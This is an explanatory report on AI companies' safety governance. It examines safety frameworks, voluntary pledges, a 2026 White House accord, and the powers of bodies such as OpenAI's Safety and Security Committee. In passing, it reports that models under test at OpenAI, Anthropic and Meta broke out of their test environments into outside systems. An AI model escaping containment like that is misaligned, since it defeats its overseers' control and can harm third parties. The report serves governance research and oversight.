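# Corporate AI safety governance as self-regulation: when internal commitments become enforceable obligations

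## What separates an aspiration from an enforceable obligation?

Corporate AI safety governance is the set of published policies, board committees, responsible officers and review teams that AI companies use to manage the dangers of their own systems. It matters most at frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The dangers are large ones, such as models that help people make biological weapons, enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or automate AI research at the level of a human expert.

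Many of these companies' promises appear in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve that had appeared by December 2025. All twelve covered safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability. Nine stated conditions for halting a release, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

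Companies wrote these rules themselves partly because no legislature had done so. In 2023 no American statute required developers to test models for such capabilities, and a company can revise its own policy far faster than a legislature can amend a law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for government oversight, argued that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough for frontier models but could build the infrastructure that formal regulation would later need. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the voluntary frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

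Self-regulation here means rules that a company or an industry writes, applies and enforces itself. *Beyond Training* (2026) defines it as relying on reputation, contract and pressure between firms for enforcement, which excludes schemes with independent auditors or accredited laboratories. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the voluntary commitments more harshly, saying that developers decide what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard and interpret the results, while no institution can compel them to delay or withdraw a model. That is a fair description of a bare pledge, but some promises now appear in documents that give someone a way to hold the company to them. Identifying those promises requires looking beyond their wording to the arrangements around them.

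### Six questions to put to a promise

An aspirational commitment is a stated intention that nobody has the right to enforce. An enforceable obligation is a duty that an identified person or body can compel the company to perform, or can punish it for breaking. *The Morality of Law* (Fuller, 1964) draws a related distinction between a morality of duty, which sets the preconditions for any purposeful social undertaking, and a morality of aspiration, which suggests the direction such an undertaking should take.

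For sorting actual documents, a scheme from the study of treaties is more use. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, measured international agreements on three scales. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is the extent to which it defines, without ambiguity, the conduct it requires. Delegation is the extent to which third parties have authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. States resemble AI companies in one respect that matters here, which is that they often write the rules that bind them and then interpret those rules themselves. For a single corporate promise, the three scales break down into six practical questions:

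1. Who owes it?
2. What exactly must they do, and by when?
3. Who has the right to demand it?
4. How would that person learn of a breach?
5. What follows a breach?
6. Can the company rewrite the promise alone?

A duty is best assigned to a named owner, meaning an identified person or body answerable for it. If it is assigned only to "the company", there may be nobody in particular to hold responsible for a failure.

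Precision matters more when there is no court or regulator to interpret a commitment. Abbott and colleagues point out that, in such settings, the actors a vague norm is supposed to govern usually decide what it means. American competition law can forbid "restraint of trade" in general terms because courts have spent more than a century defining what that covers. A safety framework that promises "appropriate" safeguards has no court to define the term. A vague rule can still be stricter than a precise one. "Drive slowly" may slow a cautious driver more than a limit of 55 miles per hour would.

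Standing, the right to demand performance, is usually narrow. In international law, only a state injured by the breach may complain. With AI safety, the people at risk may be the whole public, who have no agreement with the company and have bought nothing from it, so there can easily be no one with standing to enforce a promise made for their benefit. Even a person with standing needs information, and in this industry most of what is relevant (test results, internal incidents, the state of an unreleased model) starts out inside the company.

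A company can revise a voluntary framework at will, so the commitments in it bind only until the next revision. Arms control treaties commonly let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the state alone judges whether that has happened. A company with a voluntary framework does not need even that justification. The first version of Anthropic's framework, as GovAI recounts, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version's successors with a substantially new text, still describing the policy as a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect less than five months later. Some of this revision is desirable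 in a policy about a fast-moving technology.

### Internal, legal and reputational force

When somebody can make a company keep its word, the pressure comes from one of three places.

Internal force exists when a body inside the company can compel management. Such a body usually has a charter, which sets out its powers, members and duties. It also needs independent authority, the power to make decisions that management cannot override or get around by dismissing the decision-maker or rewriting the rules. A safety officer whom the chief executive can freely dismiss lacks this authority, even if the officer is good at the job.

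A company's internal safety body can have real power. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, testified during the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had held a model up on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, reports the testimony and finds it encouraging, but adds that the public does not know when or why the committee used these powers.

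A commitment has legal force if an outsider can go to court over a breach or impose a penalty for it, and reputational force if a breach would lose the company trust, staff or customers. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 relies mostly on reputation. President Trump called it "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Reputational pressure works only when people hear about a breach, so it is weakest where the company controls the evidence. It also depends on customers and employees caring enough to leave.

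### One promise in four documents

Suppose a developer promises, "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before release." The same words can appear on the company's blog, in a board committee's charter, in a settlement with a public authority or in a statute. The answers to the six questions in each case are roughly as follows.

| | Blog statement | Committee charter | Settlement | Statute |
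|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it? | "We" | Management, answerable to the committee | The company that signed | Every company within the statute's definition |
| What, and by when? | No definitions | Whatever the board spells out | Terms that a court can apply | Terms in the statute, or in a framework that it makes binding |
| Who can demand it? | Nobody | The committee | The authority | Whoever has the right to sue under the statute |
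| How would they learn of a breach? | Leaks, or the company's own disclosure | Reports from management | Compulsory documents and testimony | Compulsory publication and reporting |
| What follows a breach? | Lost trust, staff or customers | A blocked release, if the charter allows it | Penalties and court orders | Penalties |
| Can the company rewrite it alone? | Yes | Yes, by a vote of the board | No | Not the statute, though perhaps the framework |

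On the blog, the sentence is hardly a promise. It describes a practice in the present tense, and its key terms are open to interpretation. It is unclear whether a lightly retrained version of last month's model counts as a new model, or whether use by the company's own engineers counts as release. The one legal complication is that American law forbids deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, defines as representations, omissions or practices that are material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company that published the sentence while skipping the tests might therefore face a complaint for misleading people, but it would still have no duty to test.

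Moving a safety commitment into a committee's charter changes who owes the duty, who can demand compliance and, if the charter lets the committee hold a release, what happens after a breach. Almost nothing changes for outsiders, who may not even be able to read the charter. Not For Private Gain, for example, has asked OpenAI to publish the board resolution that defines its safety committee's powers. Such a committee also depends on management for most of what it knows, and the board that wrote its charter can ordinarily amend it.

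An outsider first gains the power to compel a company when the company settles. FTC (2025), the agency's own summary of its authority, explains that a company that settles signs a consent agreement, without admitting liability, and gives up its right to judicial review. The Commission normally puts the proposed order on the public record for thirty days of comment, then decides whether to make it final. Once the order is final, a federal court can assess a civil penalty for each violation and order the company to do what it agreed to do. The Commission can demand documents, testimony and written answers along the way. A precise definition of "test" now matters to both sides, because a judge may have to apply it. The order binds only the company that signed it, not its competitors.

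OpenAI's committee falls between the charter and the settlement. In October 2025 the company needed Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, not to object to its restructuring. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings made that decision conditional on a list of commitments. Under one, the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Another requires the company to give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance. An internal power thus became a term the company had agreed with a public official. The notice requirement also partly limits the company's ability to rewrite its governance, since it gives the attorney general time to object, though it is not in itself a veto.

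A statute extends the duty to every company that meets its definition, including those that would never have volunteered. The nearest existing example is SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The company still writes the framework and can change it, but it must publish any material change with a justification within thirty days. Scholars call this enforced self-regulation, a term that *Management-Based Regulation* credits to Braithwaite in 1982.

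### A matter of degree

No sharp line separates aspirations from obligations. Abbott and colleagues treat each of their scales as "a matter of degree" and let each vary independently of the others. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, was binding and very precise but gave outsiders little authority to apply it. They find that obligation alone ranges from unconditional duties, through duties with escape clauses and duties merely to "endeavour", to texts that expressly deny any intent to be bound. Corporate safety promises vary in a similar way, and one framework can contain several grades of promise in neighbouring paragraphs.

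Promises with little or no legal force can still change what people do. Non-binding declarations between states have shaped expectations of proper conduct and prepared the way for binding agreements, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did for the later covenant on civil and political rights. Safety frameworks have similarly made their way into legislation. There is also some evidence that they affect companies' conduct directly. Not For Private Gain, which is generally critical of OpenAI, credits the company with pausing some training and evaluation work when its Astra model approached the "critical" level for cyber capability in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. It is hard to know how much the framework contributed to the pause, because OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems, and that alone might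 have persuaded management to slow down.

An enforceable duty can be too slight to matter. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to satisfy SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. Breaking it exposes the company to penalties in California. Not For Private Gain compared the two texts and found the enforceable one weaker. The voluntary framework provides for third parties to run evaluations and stress-test safeguards, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The voluntary framework also calls for halting further development once a model reaches critical capability in certain fields, and the newer one does not. If that reading is right, the company's firmest commitments are in the document that is harder to enforce. This is a predictable response to a law that punishes companies for breaking rules they write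 themselves.

The penalty can also be small. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must have a framework, so the maximum fine for a single violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and a company might fear the bad publicity from an attorney general's lawsuit more than the fine.

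A duty can require little of a developer, whichever of the four documents contains it. A developer that promises to "test every model for dangerous capabilities before release" keeps that promise even if it finds that a model gives real help with a biological weapon and releases it anyway. Preventing the release would take a further rule on what the developer must do after a bad result. Three of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA, stated no condition for halting a deployment.

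## What have AI companies promised, and in what words?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a joint set of safety promises at the White House on 21 July 2023. President Biden called the promises voluntary and said the companies would implement them immediately (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), lists eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust.

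The eight commitments vary a good deal in strength. The companies committed to red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, by both their own staff and outsiders. But they promised only to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities and to "prioritize" research on the social risks of AI. It would be hard to show that a company had broken either of those promises. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the firmer promises also left a gap, because the companies had agreed to security testing "carried out in part by independent experts" without specifying who would audit the technology or hold them accountable.

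The 2023 commitments were also limited in scope and duration. Those that mentioned particular models covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, that left out every model the seven companies were then selling. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that the commitments were to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" arrived, and that the Biden administration announced at the same time that it was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation. Everyone involved thus presented the promises as a stopgap until there was a law. Congress has not passed one covering those issues, so on paper the 2023 commitments may still be in effect.

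### Seoul and the promise to put someone in charge

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024 went further. Each company promised to produce a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. If no safeguard could keep the risks below those thresholds, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is one of the strongest promises in this field, but the companies themselves choose the thresholds and assess whether the remaining risk is low enough.

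In the sixth Seoul commitment, companies also promised to develop and keep reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks, "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carry out the other commitments. This is the closest the early pledges came to requiring companies to put named people in charge. A threshold has little effect if no employee has the job of measuring against it, or if the person with the job lacks the staff or computing power to run the tests. Yet the Seoul text doesn't list the roles, require companies to publish who holds them or define what counts as sufficient. A company could comply by giving the safety role to the executive responsible for shipping the model on time.

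The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, fills in much of what Seoul left open. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must allocate four separate responsibilities:

- risk oversight, which means supervising how the company handles risk
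- risk ownership, which means managing the risks themselves
- support and monitoring, which means helping the risk owners and keeping watch on them
- risk assurance, which means checking that the arrangements work

The developer must describe the allocation in its safety framework and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. Separating ownership from assurance prevents one executive from both shipping the model and certifying that it is safe. Even this text needed a long official commentary, which concentrates on the four roles because the Commission found that they most needed clarification.

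### The wording of the frameworks

Companies often use firmer verbs in their frameworks than they did in the joint pledges, but attach them to standards that they apply themselves. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, a model that reaches the "High" level of capability "must" have safeguards before deployment, and those safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The requirement to have safeguards is strict, but OpenAI decides whether they are sufficient.

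Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, was blunter. It prescribed stopping development of a model at the critical level of risk and not releasing one at the high level. A model's level depended on how far it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Because of the word "uniquely", a dangerous model may not reach the threshold if a rival's model or a public library already offers the same help.

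xAI's Risk Management Framework, published in August 2025, shows that a precise commitment can still be lenient. (Elon Musk's xAI has since become part of SpaceX.) Unlike most frameworks, it contained numbers. One criterion for deployment was a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with access to the model could check whether it met this criterion, but a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass. The framework was weaker on emergencies, stating only that xAI "may" cut off users or shut down a system on learning of an imminent catastrophe.

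In February 2026, Anthropic reorganised its Responsible Scaling Policy to separate the measures it would take on its own from those it recommended for the whole industry. It also moved many of its plans into a published roadmap of goals that it did not treat as hard commitments. The change makes it easier for readers to tell goals from commitments, but it means that Anthropic has committed to fewer of its plans.

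#### Exceptions for what rivals do

Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if its competitors have weaker ones. The usual argument is that a safeguard at one company does little good if an equally capable model is available elsewhere without it. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to lower its requirements after confirming that another developer had released a high-risk system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI had to acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully adding to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

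Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework made the company's commitments depend more generally on what other developers do. Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This clause requires no triggering event or announcement. Anthropic's October 2024 policy was closer to OpenAI's. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the risk and argue for regulation to the US government.

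Google DeepMind's clause is broad enough to be called a loophole. OpenAI's is harder to judge, because the company can amend its framework whenever it likes and so doesn't need an exception to lower its standards. By writing an exception with conditions, OpenAI gave outsiders something to check, such as whether it made the promised announcement. But OpenAI also decides whether the conditions are met, and competition gives every developer a reason to conclude that its rivals are careless.

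#### Amendment

The frameworks' amendment clauses specify who inside the company must approve a change. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required approval by the board, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. OpenAI called its framework a living document and promised to review it at least once a year. Google DeepMind introduced the first version of its framework in May 2024 as "exploratory" and expected it to change significantly. None of these clauses gives a regulator, a customer or another company a veto. Requiring board approval can still slow a hasty decision, and it leaves a record of who made it.

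### The White House accord

In 2026 the federal government returned to joint pledges. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House. The meeting produced a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The public could read a later pledge, the accord of 29 September, because President Trump posted it on his social network, Truth Social, as one page of text and one page of signatures.

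Press reports give two names for the safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both accounts give the same date, six signatories and four commitments, so they describe the same document. "Super intelligence" has no technical meaning here. Trump signed an order the same day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

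Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, where he is president. Trump also signed. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, which had joined the 2023 commitments, are not among the six companies.

The core of the accord is "four layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

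1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, "during training and deployment". The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
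3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same things from outside.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer covers training as well as the pre-release testing that companies have often promised. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. The signatories extended their promise to the period in which those incidents occurred. A duty that began at release would not have covered them, because the models were still inside the company.

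In Mascellino's account, companies "should" establish the four layers, which is weak wording typical of a statement of good practice. The Free Press Journal, which quotes the text at length, says the accord "mandates" the layers, but that is the newspaper's word. The signatories made a stronger commitment when they wrote that although it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, they commit to them regardless. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

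### Dates for the first steps

The September text contained no deadlines. The companies agreed to deadlines after meeting the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published the deadlines on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them individually in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX now appears in the list of companies in place of xAI.

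| What each company has committed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that keeps watch on the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a dated roadmap for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring its own minimum standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Convene independent directors to check compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

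These items are much easier to check than the accord itself, because a company either has an auditor on 31 December or does not. But the firmest dates are for the easiest steps. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies also only "aim" to hold the board meeting, so a company whose committee never met could still have kept its commitment.

The order of the steps is also odd, because each company is to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to exist. That could be useful if the auditor helps to expose weak standards while the company is still writing them, but it could also leave the auditor with little to audit against in the first months. Under the accord's third layer, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a control designed to catch very little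 could pass.

### The accord and the six questions

The accord's duties fall on companies, and within them on teams and committees that the companies will appoint. Six executives signed the whole accord in their own names, but no individual is answerable for a particular layer. Companies that did not sign have no duties under it. Microsoft, for example, is outside the accord but did sign the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reported this newer pledge on 4 December in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia also among the signatories.

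The accord is fairly clear about the structures a company should have but vague about what those structures must achieve. Companies must find and remedy problems, but the accord sets no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and none of its four layers includes a condition for holding back a model. In that respect, the accord requires less than the Seoul commitments. The December dates are deadlines for setting up the structures.

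Nobody has a legal right to demand that the companies keep their promises. According to the Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), the pact is not legally binding and names no auditors. The task force has some informal power, since it has already got the companies to accept dates, but that power is political and depends on how much the administration cares.

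The internal teams and auditors report to the board committee, so their reports of a breach would stay within the company. Of the five steps due by the end of January, companies have to announce only the roadmap. Reporters can ask whether a company has hired an auditor, but they wouldn't learn from a yes what the auditor found.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that officials announced no mechanism for enforcing the commitments. When asked about people using models for harm, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would respond. Duball points out that he left out the FTC, which could pursue misleading claims about safety. The accord also mentions future laws, which is a mild threat. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this reference vague but thinks it leaves open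 a tougher federal regime.

The accord is a joint text, so a company cannot revise it alone, and in that respect it is stronger than a safety framework. But a company can still stop complying, and it has complete control over the internal standards on which the accord relies. Those standards will contain most of the detail.

### A start, but towards what?

The signatories presented the accord as unfinished. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg described it to reporters as a first step on which every company in the industry could agree. Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, called it only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, sounded more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

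The case for the accord is that it could become a standard. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord offers a path towards self-regulation of frontier AI and is in many ways a positive step, although other questions about governing these systems remain open. The argument has some merit. Internal controls, a separate checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee are sensible structures, and six competitors have now agreed that a responsible developer should have all four. Before September, a company without an outside auditor could present that as an ordinary business choice, which is harder to do now that its chief executive has signed a document recommending one.

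In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, published by the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December commitments support his objection so far. Each company writes its own internal minimum standards, due in January, so all six could meet the deadline with different standards. The best counter to Wheeler's objection is the accord's promise to meet regularly and develop shared standards. If those meetings produce a common text that auditors can apply to all six companies, Londono's description will fit the accord much better than it does now.

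Other critics think no version of self-regulation would be enough. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Neither the White House nor Congress seems close to providing them. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change and an "elusive" consensus had made an earlier House task force's legislative proposals obsolete.

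## Who is in charge of safety inside the companies, and what can they stop?

Several developers already have some of the structures in the White House accord, such as safety officers, advisory groups or board committees, and some explain in their safety frameworks how these people help decide whether to release a model. Most of the frameworks, though, leave the final decision to the chief executive or other senior managers. OpenAI is the clearest exception among the largest developers, because a committee of the nonprofit that controls it can halt a release.

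### OpenAI's two safety bodies

OpenAI has two safety bodies with similar names but very different powers. The Safety Advisory Group is a management body made up of company leaders from several departments. The Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

The advisory group does the routine work under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Staff test a model and report on its capabilities, and the group judges whether the model has crossed one of the framework's danger thresholds. If it has, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and recommend stronger ones. It aims to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

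The group cannot delay a model's release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI adds that management may decide without the group's participation, so the group has no ability to "filibuster". Management also appoints the members, who serve one-year terms, and the chair, who has final authority within the group. If a member kept opposing releases, management could wait for the term to end and not reappoint them. OpenAI does document its decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

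The committee has more power. When OpenAI made it an independent board committee in September 2024, its four members were Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, they could delay a release until management had dealt with their safety concerns. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's power more secure. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee's remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" in widely used AI systems, beyond threats to human existence.

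In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on model testing for the US government. His appointment brought more technical expertise, but the committee may not have enough staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee's part-time members oversee the company, although the Foundation has hired grantmaking staff. The committee can demand reports from management, but its members need to know what to request.

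The committee's independence is also incomplete. Until Christiano joined, every Foundation director except Kolter, including the committee's other members, also sat on the board of the for-profit company. In October 2026, a campaign site, *OpenAI Report Card*, counted two of the eleven Foundation directors who did not sit on both boards. Bret Taylor chairs both. A director on both boards who votes to delay a model is delaying a product of the company they help run. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could, for example, stop a training run from resuming.

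Outsiders know of the committee's two formal requests to delay a model only because Kolter testified in a lawsuit. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Doing so would be easier if the committee published its interventions, even in summary and months afterward.

#### Who answers for a missed test?

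OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU code of practice. A regulator can fine a company, but the document does not identify the person who must answer for a missed test. For details of how releases work, OpenAI refers readers to its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

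The Frontier Governance Framework lists several officers, including a Head of Preparedness, who may propose changes to it. OpenAI's lawyers run the process for making those changes. The Safety and Security Committee receives material updates "for oversight", with no stated right to reject them.

According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI responded that the team remains. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter about their dismissal from OpenAI to the committee, the advisory group and a Mission Advisory Council because they said all three hold "oversight responsibility for safety". The Preparedness Framework does not include the council in its account of who makes decisions.

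### Comparing twelve companies

For the other companies, the most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. It scores the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process.

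Each criterion has a scale from 0 to 100 percent. A framework that doesn't mention a practice gets 0, one that describes a structured approach with important gaps gets 50, and one that could hardly be better gets 100. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

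Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI second at 33 percent and a median of 18 percent. These scores are low, but the standard was deliberately demanding and came from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, and that may be a better guide to what is feasible now.

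The scores measure documents, so they are a poor guide to how safely a company behaves. A company can ignore its own commitments and still score well, while one with good practices scores badly if it hasn't written them down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. Their work is most useful as a record of which officers and committees the companies were willing to describe in public.

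#### Anthropic

Anthropic came closest to putting one person in charge. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, gave a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving relevant training and deployment decisions and making sure the policy had enough resources. The officer and the chief executive received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and would "make the ultimate determination". Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. Anthropic also committed to setting up a way for complaints about the officer to reach board members.

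The Long-Term Benefit Trust had a lesser role in these decisions. Anthropic gave it the reports on a model's safeguards before going ahead with a release, but the chief executive and the officer made the decision. The Trust also has a say in choosing directors, but that is a slow way to influence an imminent release. The evaluation does not cover the policy that replaced this version in February 2026.

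#### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has become less specific about who is responsible for safety. The second version of its framework named its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The third version replaced these names with "appropriate governance function". The councils may still be doing the same work, but readers of the framework can no longer tell which of them would review a dangerous model, let alone who sits on that council or who could overrule it.

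Microsoft was the only one of the twelve companies to designate explicit owners of risk, which it did by delegating authority to particular senior executives. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework does not clearly define the job. Meta referred to a leadership team and to consulting outside experts "where relevant". xAI described some elements of risk ownership but no structured way of reporting risks to senior managers or the board.

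The table gives the answers for six companies. The entries for OpenAI come from its own documents and its agreement with Delaware. The other entries and the governance scores come from the 2025 evaluation by Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Who answers for safety? | Who decides on a release? | Who can check or overrule them? | What does it undertake to publish? | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
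| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | Test results and reasoning for major releases | 35% |
| Anthropic (policy of May 2025) | Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and the officer | Board and Trust receive reports; no dedicated board risk committee | Summaries of evaluations | 49% |
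| Google DeepMind | Nobody named | An unnamed "governance function" | Unclear | No commitment to publish evaluation results | 12% |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | The same executives | Internal audit, with unclear scope | Capabilities, evaluations and risk classification | 25% |
| Meta | A leadership team | The same team | No standing body described | Model documentation | 15% |
| xAI | Partly described | Unclear | No structured reporting to the board | Evaluation results | 16% |

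Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI on governance even though only OpenAI described a board committee with the power to reverse management's decisions. The governance score also covers whistleblower protection, information sharing with governments and the tone set by leaders, among other things. OpenAI scored 90 percent and Anthropic 25 percent on whether the company has a board committee that oversees risk.

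#### Good at deciding, weak on dissent

Most companies can explain how they would decide whether to release a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 percent for their go/no-go procedures, the best result for any part of decision-making. The companies scored much lower on whether anyone could challenge the decision. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25 percent for board risk committees, and nine companies scored 10 percent or less. Eight had no executive risk officer. Only G42 had a formal management-level risk committee, made up of its general counsel and three officers responsible for AI and technology risk.

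Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA, scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent, for stating that its framework was subject to independent internal audit. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether those auditors would examine the models' dangers or only check that staff had followed procedure.

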